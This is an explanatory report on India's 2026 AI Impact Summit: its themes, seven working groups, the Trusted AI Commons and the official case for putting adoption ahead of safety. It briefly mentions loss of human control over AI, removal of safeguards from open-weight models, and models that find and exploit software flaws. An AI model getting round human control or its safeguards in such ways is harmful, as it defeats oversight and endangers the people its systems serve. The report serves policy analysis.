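# India's Framing of the 2026 AI Impact Summit: People, Planet, Progress and the Seven Working Groups

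## What the summit was and how India organised its agenda

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference on artificial intelligence (AI), in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of summits where governments and AI companies discuss how to manage the technology, and the first held in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. India built the agenda on three themes, called sutras, and seven working groups, called chakras. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, credits the hosts with drawing attention to unequal access to AI within and between countries.

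*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, put the summit's attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Officials first planned a two-day event on 19 and 20 February, but by December 2025 they had extended it to five days. The summit finally ran until 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, scheduled the leaders' plenary and a roundtable of chief executives for 19 February, with an exhibition, panels and a research symposium on the surrounding days.

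Britain started the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain led the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France held the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair. Bletchley was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, names two worries behind that meeting: that people would misuse such systems, for instance to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of them. Frontier risk means severe harm of this kind, including large cyberattacks. In Seoul, the governments kept to safety but added innovation and inclusion, and in Paris they moved on to sustainability, the public interest and access to infrastructure. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister,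 announced in Paris that India would host the next summit.

### How the agenda took shape

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and the IndiaAI Mission did most of the work on the summit. MeitY, under its minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, set the policy direction and coordinated with other ministries and the state governments. The IndiaAI Mission, MeitY's programme for funding computing power, data, skills and safety work, shaped the core themes.

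The ministry began by consulting the public, inviting suggestions from 6 to 30 June 2025 on MyGov, the government's platform for citizen participation. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) shows 645 submissions. Many asked for AI in Indian languages, in schools and in rural clinics. A lawyer proposed a law with three tiers of risk and outright bans in the highest tier, and another contributor sought investors for an app. The ministry also consulted more than 500 organisations and held brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris, according to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, which carries a ministry briefing. By the time of that briefing, there had been about 300 pre-summit events, 57 of them in more than 25 countries. Universities, trade bodies and think tanks ran most of these events under the summit's name.

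Public input had less scope to change the summit's headings than its volume suggests. The MyGov call asked citizens to help shape the themes, but the same text already described the summit as a shift "from action to measurable impact" and promised to bridge the divide between countries that have AI and countries that lack it. MeitY had all three sutras and all seven chakras in place when it unveiled the logo and flagship events on 18 September 2025, according to NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division. The June consultation could have influenced that list. The eight regional conferences, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, came too late to do so, but they could still affect what went under each heading, as could the more than 700 session proposals the organisers received.

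### The three sutras

A sutra in Indian tradition is a short aphorism that condenses a larger teaching. The organisers used the word more loosely. In IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* it means a guiding principle, or a thread that "weave[s] together wisdom and action". The press office gave its definitions of the three in Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which came out on 8 February, eight days before the opening:

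- **People** means human-centred AI that protects rights, improves access to services, builds trust and spreads its benefits fairly.
- **Planet** means environmentally sustainable AI: energy-efficient systems, responsible use of resources, and applications that help with climate action and resilience.
- **Progress** means inclusive economic and technological advance through innovation, training and the use of AI to raise productivity and growth.

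The February wording of People, Planet and Progress is broad enough to cover almost anything, and it leaves unclear where safety belongs. IndiaAI's background note gives longer, more useful definitions. It lists "safe and trusted AI deployment" as one of three concerns under People, alongside human development and inclusion. Planet covers resource efficiency and scientific discovery. Progress covers access to computing power, data and models, and the use of AI in health, education, governance and farming. Under these definitions, three of the working groups fall under People and two each under Planet and Progress.

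The summit's sutras are easy to confuse with the seven sutras in India's domestic AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released in 2025. The domestic sutras are principles for governing AI inside India. The guidelines also propose a national group to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, and proper resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The summit's sutras, People, Planet and Progress, are themes for an international meeting and have no regulatory force. MP-IDSA describes the domestic guidelines as explicitly adhering to "the seven Chakras", probably confusing their seven principles with the summit's seven working groups, which are called chakras.

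### The seven chakras

IndiaAI modelled the summit's seven working groups on chakras, the energy centres of the body that, in Indian philosophy, a person has to keep in harmony. Applying the idea of focused energy, it gave each group of countries and international organisations one field to cover. An Indian official or academic chaired every group, with one or two foreign co-chairs. For example, the Philippines and Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital, Switzerland and Nigeria co-chaired inclusion, and France was the only co-chair for resilience. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in at least some of this work.

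The table lists the task the bureau gave each group and the group's main output. The outputs come from the New Delhi Declaration, the summit's closing text, as published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Chakra | Task | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Fair access to skills and an inclusive transition for workers | Voluntary principles for reskilling, with a playbook on workforce development |
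| Inclusion for social empowerment | AI that is inclusive by design and represents diverse communities | A voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted systems with transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and practices |
| Science | Faster frontier science, more collaboration and wider sharing of breakthroughs | The International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
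| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Sustainable, resource-efficient AI that strengthens climate resilience | Voluntary principles on resilient and efficient AI, with a playbook on infrastructure |
| Democratising AI resources | Equitable access to the basic resources for building AI | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for economic development and social good | Higher productivity, innovation and inclusive development | The Global AI Impact Commons |

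Nothing in the right-hand column is binding. Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India's growing role in global AI discussions* (2025) reports that Jitin Prasada, minister of state at MeitY, told parliament on 3 December 2025 that the summit was to produce long-term recommendations rather than "immediate binding regulations".

India used the seven chakras to promote its own AI policy as well as to plan international talks. After stating each group's task, the Press Information Bureau spends most of its February paper on what India has already done in that field. Under democratising resources, it lists a portal that offers more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) at under 100 rupees an hour, which it puts at less than half the going rate abroad. Under inclusion, it describes Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that answers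 over 20,000 farmers' queries a day in 11 regional languages. The paper covers Indian programmes in detail but includes little about what the other hundred countries were negotiating, which is fairly normal for a host government's publicity.

### From a sutra to a charter

The sutras were officially meant to supply the principles, and the chakras to turn them into action. The group on democratising AI resources is a good case for examining how this went in practice because the intermediate steps are on record.

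The working group's starting point was the Progress sutra, which calls for wider access to data, computing power and models. The organisers made the case for this in an attachment to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025). They argued that a few places hold most of the computing power, good datasets, advanced models and specialist talent, so many countries, above all in the Global South, risk missing out on the benefits of AI. Wider access would also help richer countries, they argued, by making supply chains less fragile, reducing bias by including more of the world in the training data, and opening new markets for AI products. As a precedent, they pointed to digital public infrastructure, the shared basic systems on which others can build services. India's examples are Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and UPI, its payments network. The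 organisers suggested that countries could come to treat the basic resources of AI in the same way, as global public goods.

This comparison works better for open datasets and models than for chips. Any number of countries can copy an open dataset or download an open model. A chip running one user's job is unavailable to others, and somebody has to buy it and pay for the electricity. The organisers seem to have seen this difficulty, since two of their three questions to delegates were about how to pool infrastructure and what technology companies, development institutions and advanced economies should contribute.

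Delegates first met online on 6 November 2025 for ninety minutes, with ten set aside for a presentation of the group's priorities and deliverables and fifty-five for open discussion. Written comments were due a week later. Over 30 countries eventually took part, with Egypt and Kenya as co-chairs. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) describes the process as bottom-up, with an agenda drawn from consultations, bilateral talks and outreach beyond official channels. Saurabh Garg chaired the group, so he knows how it worked but also has a stake in how it is described. India had written the issue note before the first meeting, which makes the process somewhat less bottom-up, although earlier consultations may well have informed the note.

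The result was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The Ministry of External Affairs text describes it as voluntary and without binding force. Its aims are to give more countries access to the basic resources of AI, encourage innovation that suits local needs and make each country's AI sector more resilient, all within that country's own laws. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter. The declaration as a whole had 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. In it, the endorsers only "take note of" the charter, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging a document without endorsing it. Singh and Garg therefore overstate the charter's status when they say the declaration adopted it. Most of the governments that endorsed the declaration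 did not endorse the charter, the summit's main statement on sharing AI resources.

The group's other product was MAITRI, a platform to connect governments, researchers and institutions to data, models and computing power so that countries do not each have to start from scratch. Before the summit, MP-IDSA had called the roadmap for democratisation vague and urged India to lead a multilateral pool of computing power, open to researchers from the Global South according to need. The charter is not binding, so it does not create such a pool, but MAITRI might become one if countries with spare chips choose to contribute them.

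The Global AI Impact Commons, from the group on economic development and social good, is easier to build because countries share experience rather than hardware. It is an online repository of AI projects that have already helped a specific group of people, such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry follows the same format, listing the project's outcomes, partners, measures of impact, and the money, staff and technology it needed. The repository is meant for officials in, for example, a health or justice ministry who want to know whether something that worked elsewhere could work in their own country. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, it needs modest resources and suits courts with a common-law history. Courts in Africa are now piloting it.

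Many AI projects in poorer countries do well in a trial but go no further, which is the problem the repository is meant to solve. Whether a website can do much about that depends on upkeep. Singh and colleagues warn that the entries will go out of date without permanent staff and steady funding, and they want the Commons to include projects that failed or caused harm. The second suggestion seems to me more important, or at least its omission would be harder to fix later, because an official who reads only success stories cannot tell how often similar projects fail.

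## Why the government put impact first: the case made by Modi, Vaishnaw and their officials

The charter and the repositories follow from a view of what an AI summit in the Global South is for. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, described that view two months before the summit in an interview published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, as *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). He said India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and towards what AI could do for human development. He traced the change to Modi, who had repeatedly told officials to approach AI with a positive outlook rather than fear.

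### Modi's address

Modi made the case himself when he inaugurated the summit on 19 February 2026, speaking mostly in Hindi. *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (narendramodi.in, 2026) has the full text, and his office's website (PMINDIA, 2026) has an English summary.

Modi began by comparing AI to fire, writing and wireless signals, inventions whose consequences nobody foresaw, but said AI was moving faster and on a larger scale. The real question, he said in translated remarks, was what "we do with Artificial Intelligence in the present", not what it might do in the future. His strongest precedent was nuclear power, since the world had seen both its destruction and its benefits. He argued that AI would cause disruption if left without direction but would bring solutions if steered well.

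Governments manage nuclear power with inspections, export controls and treaties, all of which require anticipating what might go wrong. Modi proposed no equivalent for AI and drew only the general lesson that it should be human-centric rather than machine-centric.

Next he asked for AI to have an open sky while people keep command. His example was GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the final decision to the traveller. That is a fair model for a chatbot that advises a farmer on pests. It fits AI agents less well, because they carry out many steps on their own and a person who approves only the goal may never see those steps. The week before, in The Hindu's *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026), Krishnan had called the practical use of agents uncertain and the larger vision "still far off". By June, Singh and Ravindran (2026), in the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's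 AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, were discussing models that find software flaws by themselves and exploit them over several steps.

The centrepiece of the address was MANAV, a five-part acronym that spells the Hindi word for human. Modi gave each part a sentence. The Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), published the same day, matched each part with Indian programmes.

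| Part of MANAV | Modi's explanation (partly translated) | The government's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and ethical systems | AI should rest on ethical guidelines | AI literacy in schools; 250,946 pledges of responsible AI use within 24 hours, a Guinness record |
| Accountable governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget above 10,300 crore rupees (103 billion); the domestic AI Governance Guidelines |
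| National sovereignty | Whoever's data it is has the right to it | Indian chips, computing power and models |
| Accessible and inclusive | A multiplier, not a monopoly | Shared processors, datasets and models |
| Valid and legitimate | Lawful and verifiable | Rules on synthetic content; projects on bias, privacy, auditing and risk assessment |

The meaning of "national sovereignty" differs between official versions. PMINDIA translates Modi's phrase as data belonging to "its rightful owner", who could be a patient or a farmer. Modi (2026), in *PM Modi on Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI*, a signed English article from 23 February, used the phrase "national rights over data" instead. The difference matters to anyone who wants to keep medical records away from the state. MANAV also sets no limit on how capable a system may be and requires no tests before release, though both would fit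 naturally under "verifiable".

Modi then spoke about work, mainly the jobs that AI would create and the need for lifelong training. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, but that India believes AI will benefit the world only if its makers share it. Once the code is open, he said, millions of young people can make it better and safer.

He also called for global standards, saying that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and other fabricated content were destabilising open societies. He argued that digital content should carry authenticity labels, as food carries nutrition labels, backed by watermarks and clear sourcing. MeitY had just amended India's IT rules to require labels on synthetic content, and the same amendment cut the time platforms have to take down unlawful content from 24–36 hours to two or three, according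 to The Hindu. Modi also said that AI should be child-safe and guided by families, just as schools curate their syllabus.

Near the end, he said that people see either *bhay* (fear) or *bhagya* (fortune) in AI. He added that those who see fear always talk that way. He said India sees both fortune and its future in AI.

In his address, Modi warned of development without direction, people reduced to data points or raw material, monopoly, secrecy, deepfakes and products unsafe for children. He did not mention cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or job losses. He touched on loss of human control, one of the two worries behind Bletchley, only indirectly, in the GPS passage. There he said people should keep command, but he did not discuss how an AI system might take it from them.

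### What the ministers and officials added

Vaishnaw talked about risk more often than Modi did, usually alongside the benefits. Outlook Business (2026) reported that on 16 February, the summit's first day, he asked how to maximise benefits "while containing the harms". He raised disinformation, deepfakes and the question of whether AI companies fairly reward the creators whose work they train on. "Innovation without trust is a liability," he said in a discussion that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *India seeks global solution to tackle AI's dark side*. On 18 February he asked researchers for concrete suggestions on making AI safe, according to Open Magazine's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The next day he made a similar request to the "topmost brains" at the summit and said that human safety and dignity must stay central, Business Today (2026) reported.

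Vaishnaw calls his approach "techno-legal", meaning that it combines legal safeguards with technical ones built into AI systems. He argues that legislation alone cannot contain the harms, in the edited remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026). He points to the AI Safety Institute, a virtual body through which universities develop technical remedies. He told reporters on 20 February that the government had planned one institute and now had twelve working as a network, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

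On adoption, Open Magazine's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying that smaller, specialised models could handle over 90 per cent of uses at lower cost. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* relays an Economic Times interview in which Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, agreed that such models were "perfectly okay" for most of India's needs. Singh wanted an open repository of AI tools for farming, health and education, aimed at countries that cannot afford to build or buy frontier systems. He also proposed a "Trust Commons" for work on bias, deepfakes and watermarking, and a common fund to support both.

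In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Krishnan said AI is "probably the last opportunity" for countries such as India to become rich "before they grow old". He argues in *S. Krishnan, Secretary, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology* that an ageing population will eventually limit growth, so a poor country has to become productive before then. He gave CSIS examples of how AI could help. Diagnostic tools could help a small number of doctors serve more patients. A vegetable seller with no credit history could get a loan if a bank used AI to analyse her digital payments.

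He also acknowledged the dangers. AI Spectrum India, a trade site, paraphrases him as warning of "unchecked concentration and misuse" and proposing that AI be treated as a public good under transparent governance. He told The Hindu that the government was ready to regulate when needed, and NDTV reports that he insisted on keeping a human in the loop to catch mistakes.

Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, said at the United Nations in New York on 16 December 2025 that the summit's success should depend on the lives it improves rather than the number of declarations it produces, according to Press Information Bureau's *Shri Jitin Prasada, Union Minister of State addresses and event* (2025). This is a good standard, but a summit has no obvious way to count improved lives. Signatures are easy to count, and at the briefing on 20 February, Vaishnaw said that more than 70 countries had signed the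 declaration, compared with about 60 in Paris. He joked that Abhishek Singh would not get his day off, because the government wanted to push the number up and set a record.

### Testing the argument

These statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Most people do not yet have the benefits of AI.
2. A few companies and countries hold the resources for providing them.
3. Sharing AI makes it better and safer.
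4. Opening a summit with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, would discourage useful deployment.

It is plausible that most people still lack AI's benefits. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Krishnan for CSIS, cited OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, about a tenth of humanity. India was ChatGPT's second-largest market, though use is a poor measure of benefit. But AI can also harm people who don't use it. A clinic that has never used AI can still lose its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack, so low access is a reason to worry about frontier risk as well as to promote adoption. The government could fairly reply that the clinic needs better tools to defend itself and will get them by adopting AI.

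The concentration of resources is easier to establish, at least at the frontier. When Nidhi Singh said that a few countries and institutions controlled access to the most capable models, Balaraman Ravindran, her guest on the podcast, interrupted to say "two countries." India's preference for small models does little to reduce that concentration. Small models may well cover 90 per cent of uses, but the rest could include the ones that matter most for security. Ravindran said that India has to rely on foreign models to find flaws in its software, and that Indian models may not be able to find them because their developers had concentrated on other applications.

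The reply is mostly about money. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the government's own Economic Survey warned against chasing frontier models because India has limited computing power and energy. Ravindran still thinks India should try to join the two leaders.

#### Does open code make AI safer?

Modi's claim has a good precedent in ordinary software, where outsiders often find and fix faults. An AI model is different because its behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which volunteers cannot read like code. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy indefinitely.

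When Singh and Ravindran discussed this problem in June, Ravindran found the seemingly significant hacking abilities of open-weight models "even more concerning" than those of one restricted system. He said the side effects would be difficult to control with so many open models available. Yet when Singh asked for a quick verdict on whether open-source models were good or bad for safety, Ravindran answered "net positive".

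Both positions can be right if openness helps defenders more than attackers. Ravindran expects that people who act quickly will use the same models to find and patch security holes first, and that automated checks will become routine in software testing. Open models also matter more to a country like India, because a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model but cannot take back one that Indian engineers have already downloaded.

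This is a good reply, but it depends on how quickly systems are patched. A large bank might take days, while a district hospital with old software could take years. The reply also covers only cyberattacks, and there is no such quick patch for a biological weapon. Modi's claim is far more convincing for a model that gives crop advice than for the most capable models in the world, but he made no distinction between sharing the two.

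#### Is existential risk the wrong place to start?

Ravindran, an academic at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, makes the fullest argument for this premise. He does not speak for the government, but he chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI and led the committee that drafted India's domestic guidelines.

He told Singh that existential risk is a fine topic for countries that do not rely on AI for basic services. In the Global South, he argued, AI could improve health care, education and public services for a great many people, and governments can work out the safeguards as they deploy it. He therefore thought that starting with the announcement of "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" was the wrong framing.

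Ravindran gave no basis for the figure and may only have meant that the risk is tiny. Taken literally, it is one in a million. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Those are also guesses, but even the lower one is 50,000 times Ravindran's.

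The gap matters because his argument weighs a risk against a benefit. A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is 8,000 expected deaths, which better basic health care could easily outweigh, but a 5 per cent chance is 400 million.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on the number. A tool that reads X-rays in a rural clinic adds practically nothing to the risk of extinction, and most of the governments at the New Delhi summit have no frontier AI companies to regulate, so it is reasonable for them to begin with what they can do.

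The idea that talk of catastrophe puts people off has less support. The Bletchley summit opened with such talk in 2023. Two years later, a Pew survey that Allen cited to Krishnan found 19 per cent of Indians more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. Ministries and lenders may be more nervous than the public, but Ravindran gave no example of one that held back. He was also objecting to an exclusive focus on safety, which the summit series had already dropped in Seoul. Frontier risk also covers more than extinction. Ravindran corrected Singh to "weeks" when she said the picture had changed in the months since the summit.

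WITNESS, a human rights group, welcomes the turn towards development but considers it incomplete without a human rights framework. It argues that rights create clear legal obligations, while the language of "trust and safety" leaves compliance open to interpretation.

#### Fear and fortune

AI can justify fear and also bring fortune, as Modi's own nuclear comparison shows. In his defence, he was encouraging a young audience and courting investors, and his government still regulated deepfakes. But contrasting fear with fortune is unhelpful, because if people see warnings about AI as habitual, they have little reason to check whether a particular warning is correct.

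Vaishnaw has since moved towards regulation. In December 2025 Krishnan had said that India would not "rush headlong" into it, but on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said the time had come for regulation, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety "the most important point", with deepfakes as his main example, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). By 23 October he was saying that AI's risks warranted a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The paper is now late, and on 6 December, amid international concern about AI and encryption, the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

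## The working group on safe and trusted AI: its task, its members and what it produced

The organisers assigned safety to one of the seven working groups, Safe and Trusted AI. The summit's declaration replaced "safe" with "secure", which changes the meaning: a safe system does not cause harm, while a secure one resists attack and misuse. A trusted system, in the sense relevant here, is one that people have good reason to rely on.

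A health ministry in southern Africa might offer pregnant women a chatbot in their own language. At a summit session, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained that the phrase for a woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A chatbot that misses the meaning could tell a woman in labour that she has nothing to worry about, which would make it unsafe even if it were secure against hackers. It would be insecure if a stranger could make it reveal other women's messages, however good its advice, and such a leak would also be a safety problem because it could harm those women. Even if the chatbot were both safe and secure, a midwife would have little reason to trust it without published test results.

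Ravindran, the group's chair, said on his podcast with Singh that trust is broader than safety, because AI should be safe and people should also see it as safe. Good publicity can make a system look safe without changing it, so a group that aims at trust needs tests that outsiders can check.

Official descriptions of the group emphasize trust. The Press Information Bureau described the group's task as building "globally trusted AI systems" with shared safeguards. MeitY's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) describes the aim as an ecosystem of transparency, reliability and public trust, with responsible innovation and fairly shared benefits. The descriptions address safety through reliability and safeguards, and neither mentions security.

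Krishnan wrote in his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that without robust trust and safety measures, societal and systemic risks could hold back adoption. That is true of the pregnancy chatbot, which women will stop using if it becomes known for bad advice. Concern about adoption is a weaker reason to act on harms to people other than the user, because a criminal who uses a model to write malware may be very satisfied with it.

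### The members and the Chennai conclave

Ravindran's co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan. Only countries and international organisations took part in the group, and Ravindran told Nidhi Singh that it had no companies. He recalled discussing wording and mechanisms with his co-chairs, but no disagreement over the substance of the documents. All three thought that regulation should not stifle adoption. Their agreement probably made the work quicker, but it also meant that none of them was likely to push for stricter rules.

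Companies did have a chance to make their case at a conclave in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which Ravindran heads at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, held it with the IndiaAI Mission. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro. It also lists the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Peter Mattson gave a keynote by video. He is president of MLCommons, an organisation that AI companies fund to maintain shared tests.

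The conclave also had two closed roundtables, each planned for about 20 people in the room and others online. One covered AI governance guidelines and the other an "AI Safety Commons", and these became the group's two products. Mohammad Safirulla, a director at the IndiaAI Mission, said the discussions would feed into the leaders' declaration, according to IIT Madras (2025).

### How the Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons

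A commons here is a pool of resources that anyone may use. The Chennai programme proposed that the commons contain datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), tools and frameworks, best practices, and governance protocols. All were to serve the Global South in particular.

By February the AI Safety Commons had a new name. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, includes a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons". The planned contents had hardly changed, and Singh and colleagues were still using the old name in April, so this looks more like a change of presentation than of purpose.

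Countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI, but many lack the tools, technical support and institutions to apply them. The framework is meant to address this problem through what Varsha Radhakrishnan, in a commentary for CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, describes as an open, federated repository. "Federated" usually means that resources stay with the organisations that made them, while a central site helps people find them. The repository would hold benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

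Researchers and organisations would contribute to the Commons voluntarily, and each country could take what it needed and adapt it to its own laws. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. At the summit, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others in calling for submissions of open-source tools by 31 March 2026. They planned to feature selected tools in the OECD's catalogue and use the submissions to shape the Commons.

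CPPR reports that by February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had endorsed the Commons. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the United States. Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea, so American expertise may reach the Commons without the US government's endorsement. Support was also easy to give, since the framework imposes no compliance duties or liability.

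The bigger weakness is money. Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough funding to develop anything itself. For now it would collect other people's work and make it easier to find, and he hoped the gaps this exposed would later attract research money. In June he said the team had begun gathering resources and an announcement would come soon. The Commons does not seem to have launched since then.

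### Testing the chatbot

If the Commons were running, the ministry with the pregnancy chatbot could first search it for a test of maternal health advice. If it found one in English, midwives and local speakers would have to rewrite the questions in the words women use, including "thrown away water", and agree on which messages need an urgent reply.

Say the midwives write 200 messages that describe emergencies. The chatbot misses 2 of them in English, or 1 per cent, and 12 in the local language, or 6 per cent. Testing only in English would have falsely reassured the ministry. After the developer fixes the problem, the midwives need a fresh set of messages, because the chatbot may have improved only on the ones they had already tried. Even if the chatbot caught every emergency in 200 new messages, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent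 confidence level. If 10,000 women a year reported emergencies to the chatbot, it could miss up to about 150 of them.

The ministry could next use a red-teaming framework to check security, for example by trying to extract another patient's messages. It could publish the results so that midwives can judge the chatbot for themselves. It could also add its new test to the Commons for use by a neighbouring country that shares the language.

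This would help a ministry with few technical staff, but the hard part would be finding a suitable test. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the summit session that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. The Commons cannot pay the midwives to fill that gap. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft added that evaluation has to be continuous. A developer's update could bring back a fault that the ministry had fixed. If the ministry launched despite a bad result, the Commons would have no power to stop it.

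Indian ministries may have an easier time. AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, is building tests of safety and capability in Indian settings, according to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks*. The tests cover questions that Indian users often ask, such as how to apply for a licence. One concern is whether models built in the West would flag suspicious requests involving Aadhaar details. In July 2026 the lab expected to release the tests soon.

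### The Global South research network

Ravindran also helped start the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a research network that could supply some of the missing tests. It began on 20 February 2026 with five founding partners: Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The network is a group of research and civil society organisations, not an official product of the working group, though Ravindran said it had the IndiaAI Mission's blessing.

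Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year. The members planned to build benchmarks in several languages, classify the ways AI harms women, write guidance on public procurement, improve evaluation methods, and test whether AI tools help health workers. At the launch, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said that identifying the risks of frontier AI was not enough without tools and benchmarks to address them.

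The procurement project may matter most. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch session that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Governments could create a penalty by refusing to buy chatbots that fail a test, which requires no treaty and often no new law. This would have less effect on models that governments never planned to buy.

### The Guidance Note on AI Governance

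The working group's other product, the Guidance Note, is a checklist for governments writing an AI policy. It identifies the issues such a policy should address and leaves the answers to each government. Ravindran described it as neither a framework nor a policy that a country could simply adopt. According to Nidhi Singh, 22 countries endorsed it, the same number as for the Commons.

Many of the issues concern what Ravindran calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power, and others concern regulation. He said the working group's first draft borrowed principles from India's domestic guidelines, and that the note included parts of the wider system the guidelines propose. The guidelines rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting, partly because technical safeguards are still immature.

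Ravindran defended the lack of firm rules by arguing that almost none of the supporting countries would have accepted a prescriptive text, and that countries differ too much for one to work. He is probably right that they would have rejected it. His argument about differences is strong for school chatbots or medical records, where language, law and custom vary, but weaker for a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, because the danger is much the same in Brazil as in Japan.

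Neither Radhakrishnan's account of the Commons nor Ravindran's account of the note mentions tests for such dangerous capabilities, loss of human control, or the testing of models before release. The Commons could hold some relevant tools, since red-teaming methods work on many kinds of fault. But an open repository is a poor place for the most sensitive tests, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could teach someone how to make a weapon. Testing before release requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, which neither document obliges any company to do.

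### Safety work inside India

India has a broader programme at home. The government has selected 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission to build tools for safety, reducing bias, transparency and accountability, according to the Press Information Bureau's February paper on the chakras. The paper also lists Mission Digital ShramSetu under its safety heading. This is a proposal by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to make AI accessible and affordable for informal workers. Nothing in the description concerns preventing harm from AI, so the scheme would fit better under inclusion, where the paper already discusses informal workers.

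#### The AI Governance Guidelines

Ravindran's drafting committee, which MeitY appointed in July 2025, adapted the seven principles in the domestic guidelines from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. When the ministry released the guidelines that November, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, called "Do No Harm" the core principle, according to MeitY (2025). The third principle, "Innovation over Restraint", is that policymakers should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all other things are equal. Because other things are rarely equal, the principle settles few cases, but it does show that the committee leaned towards innovation.

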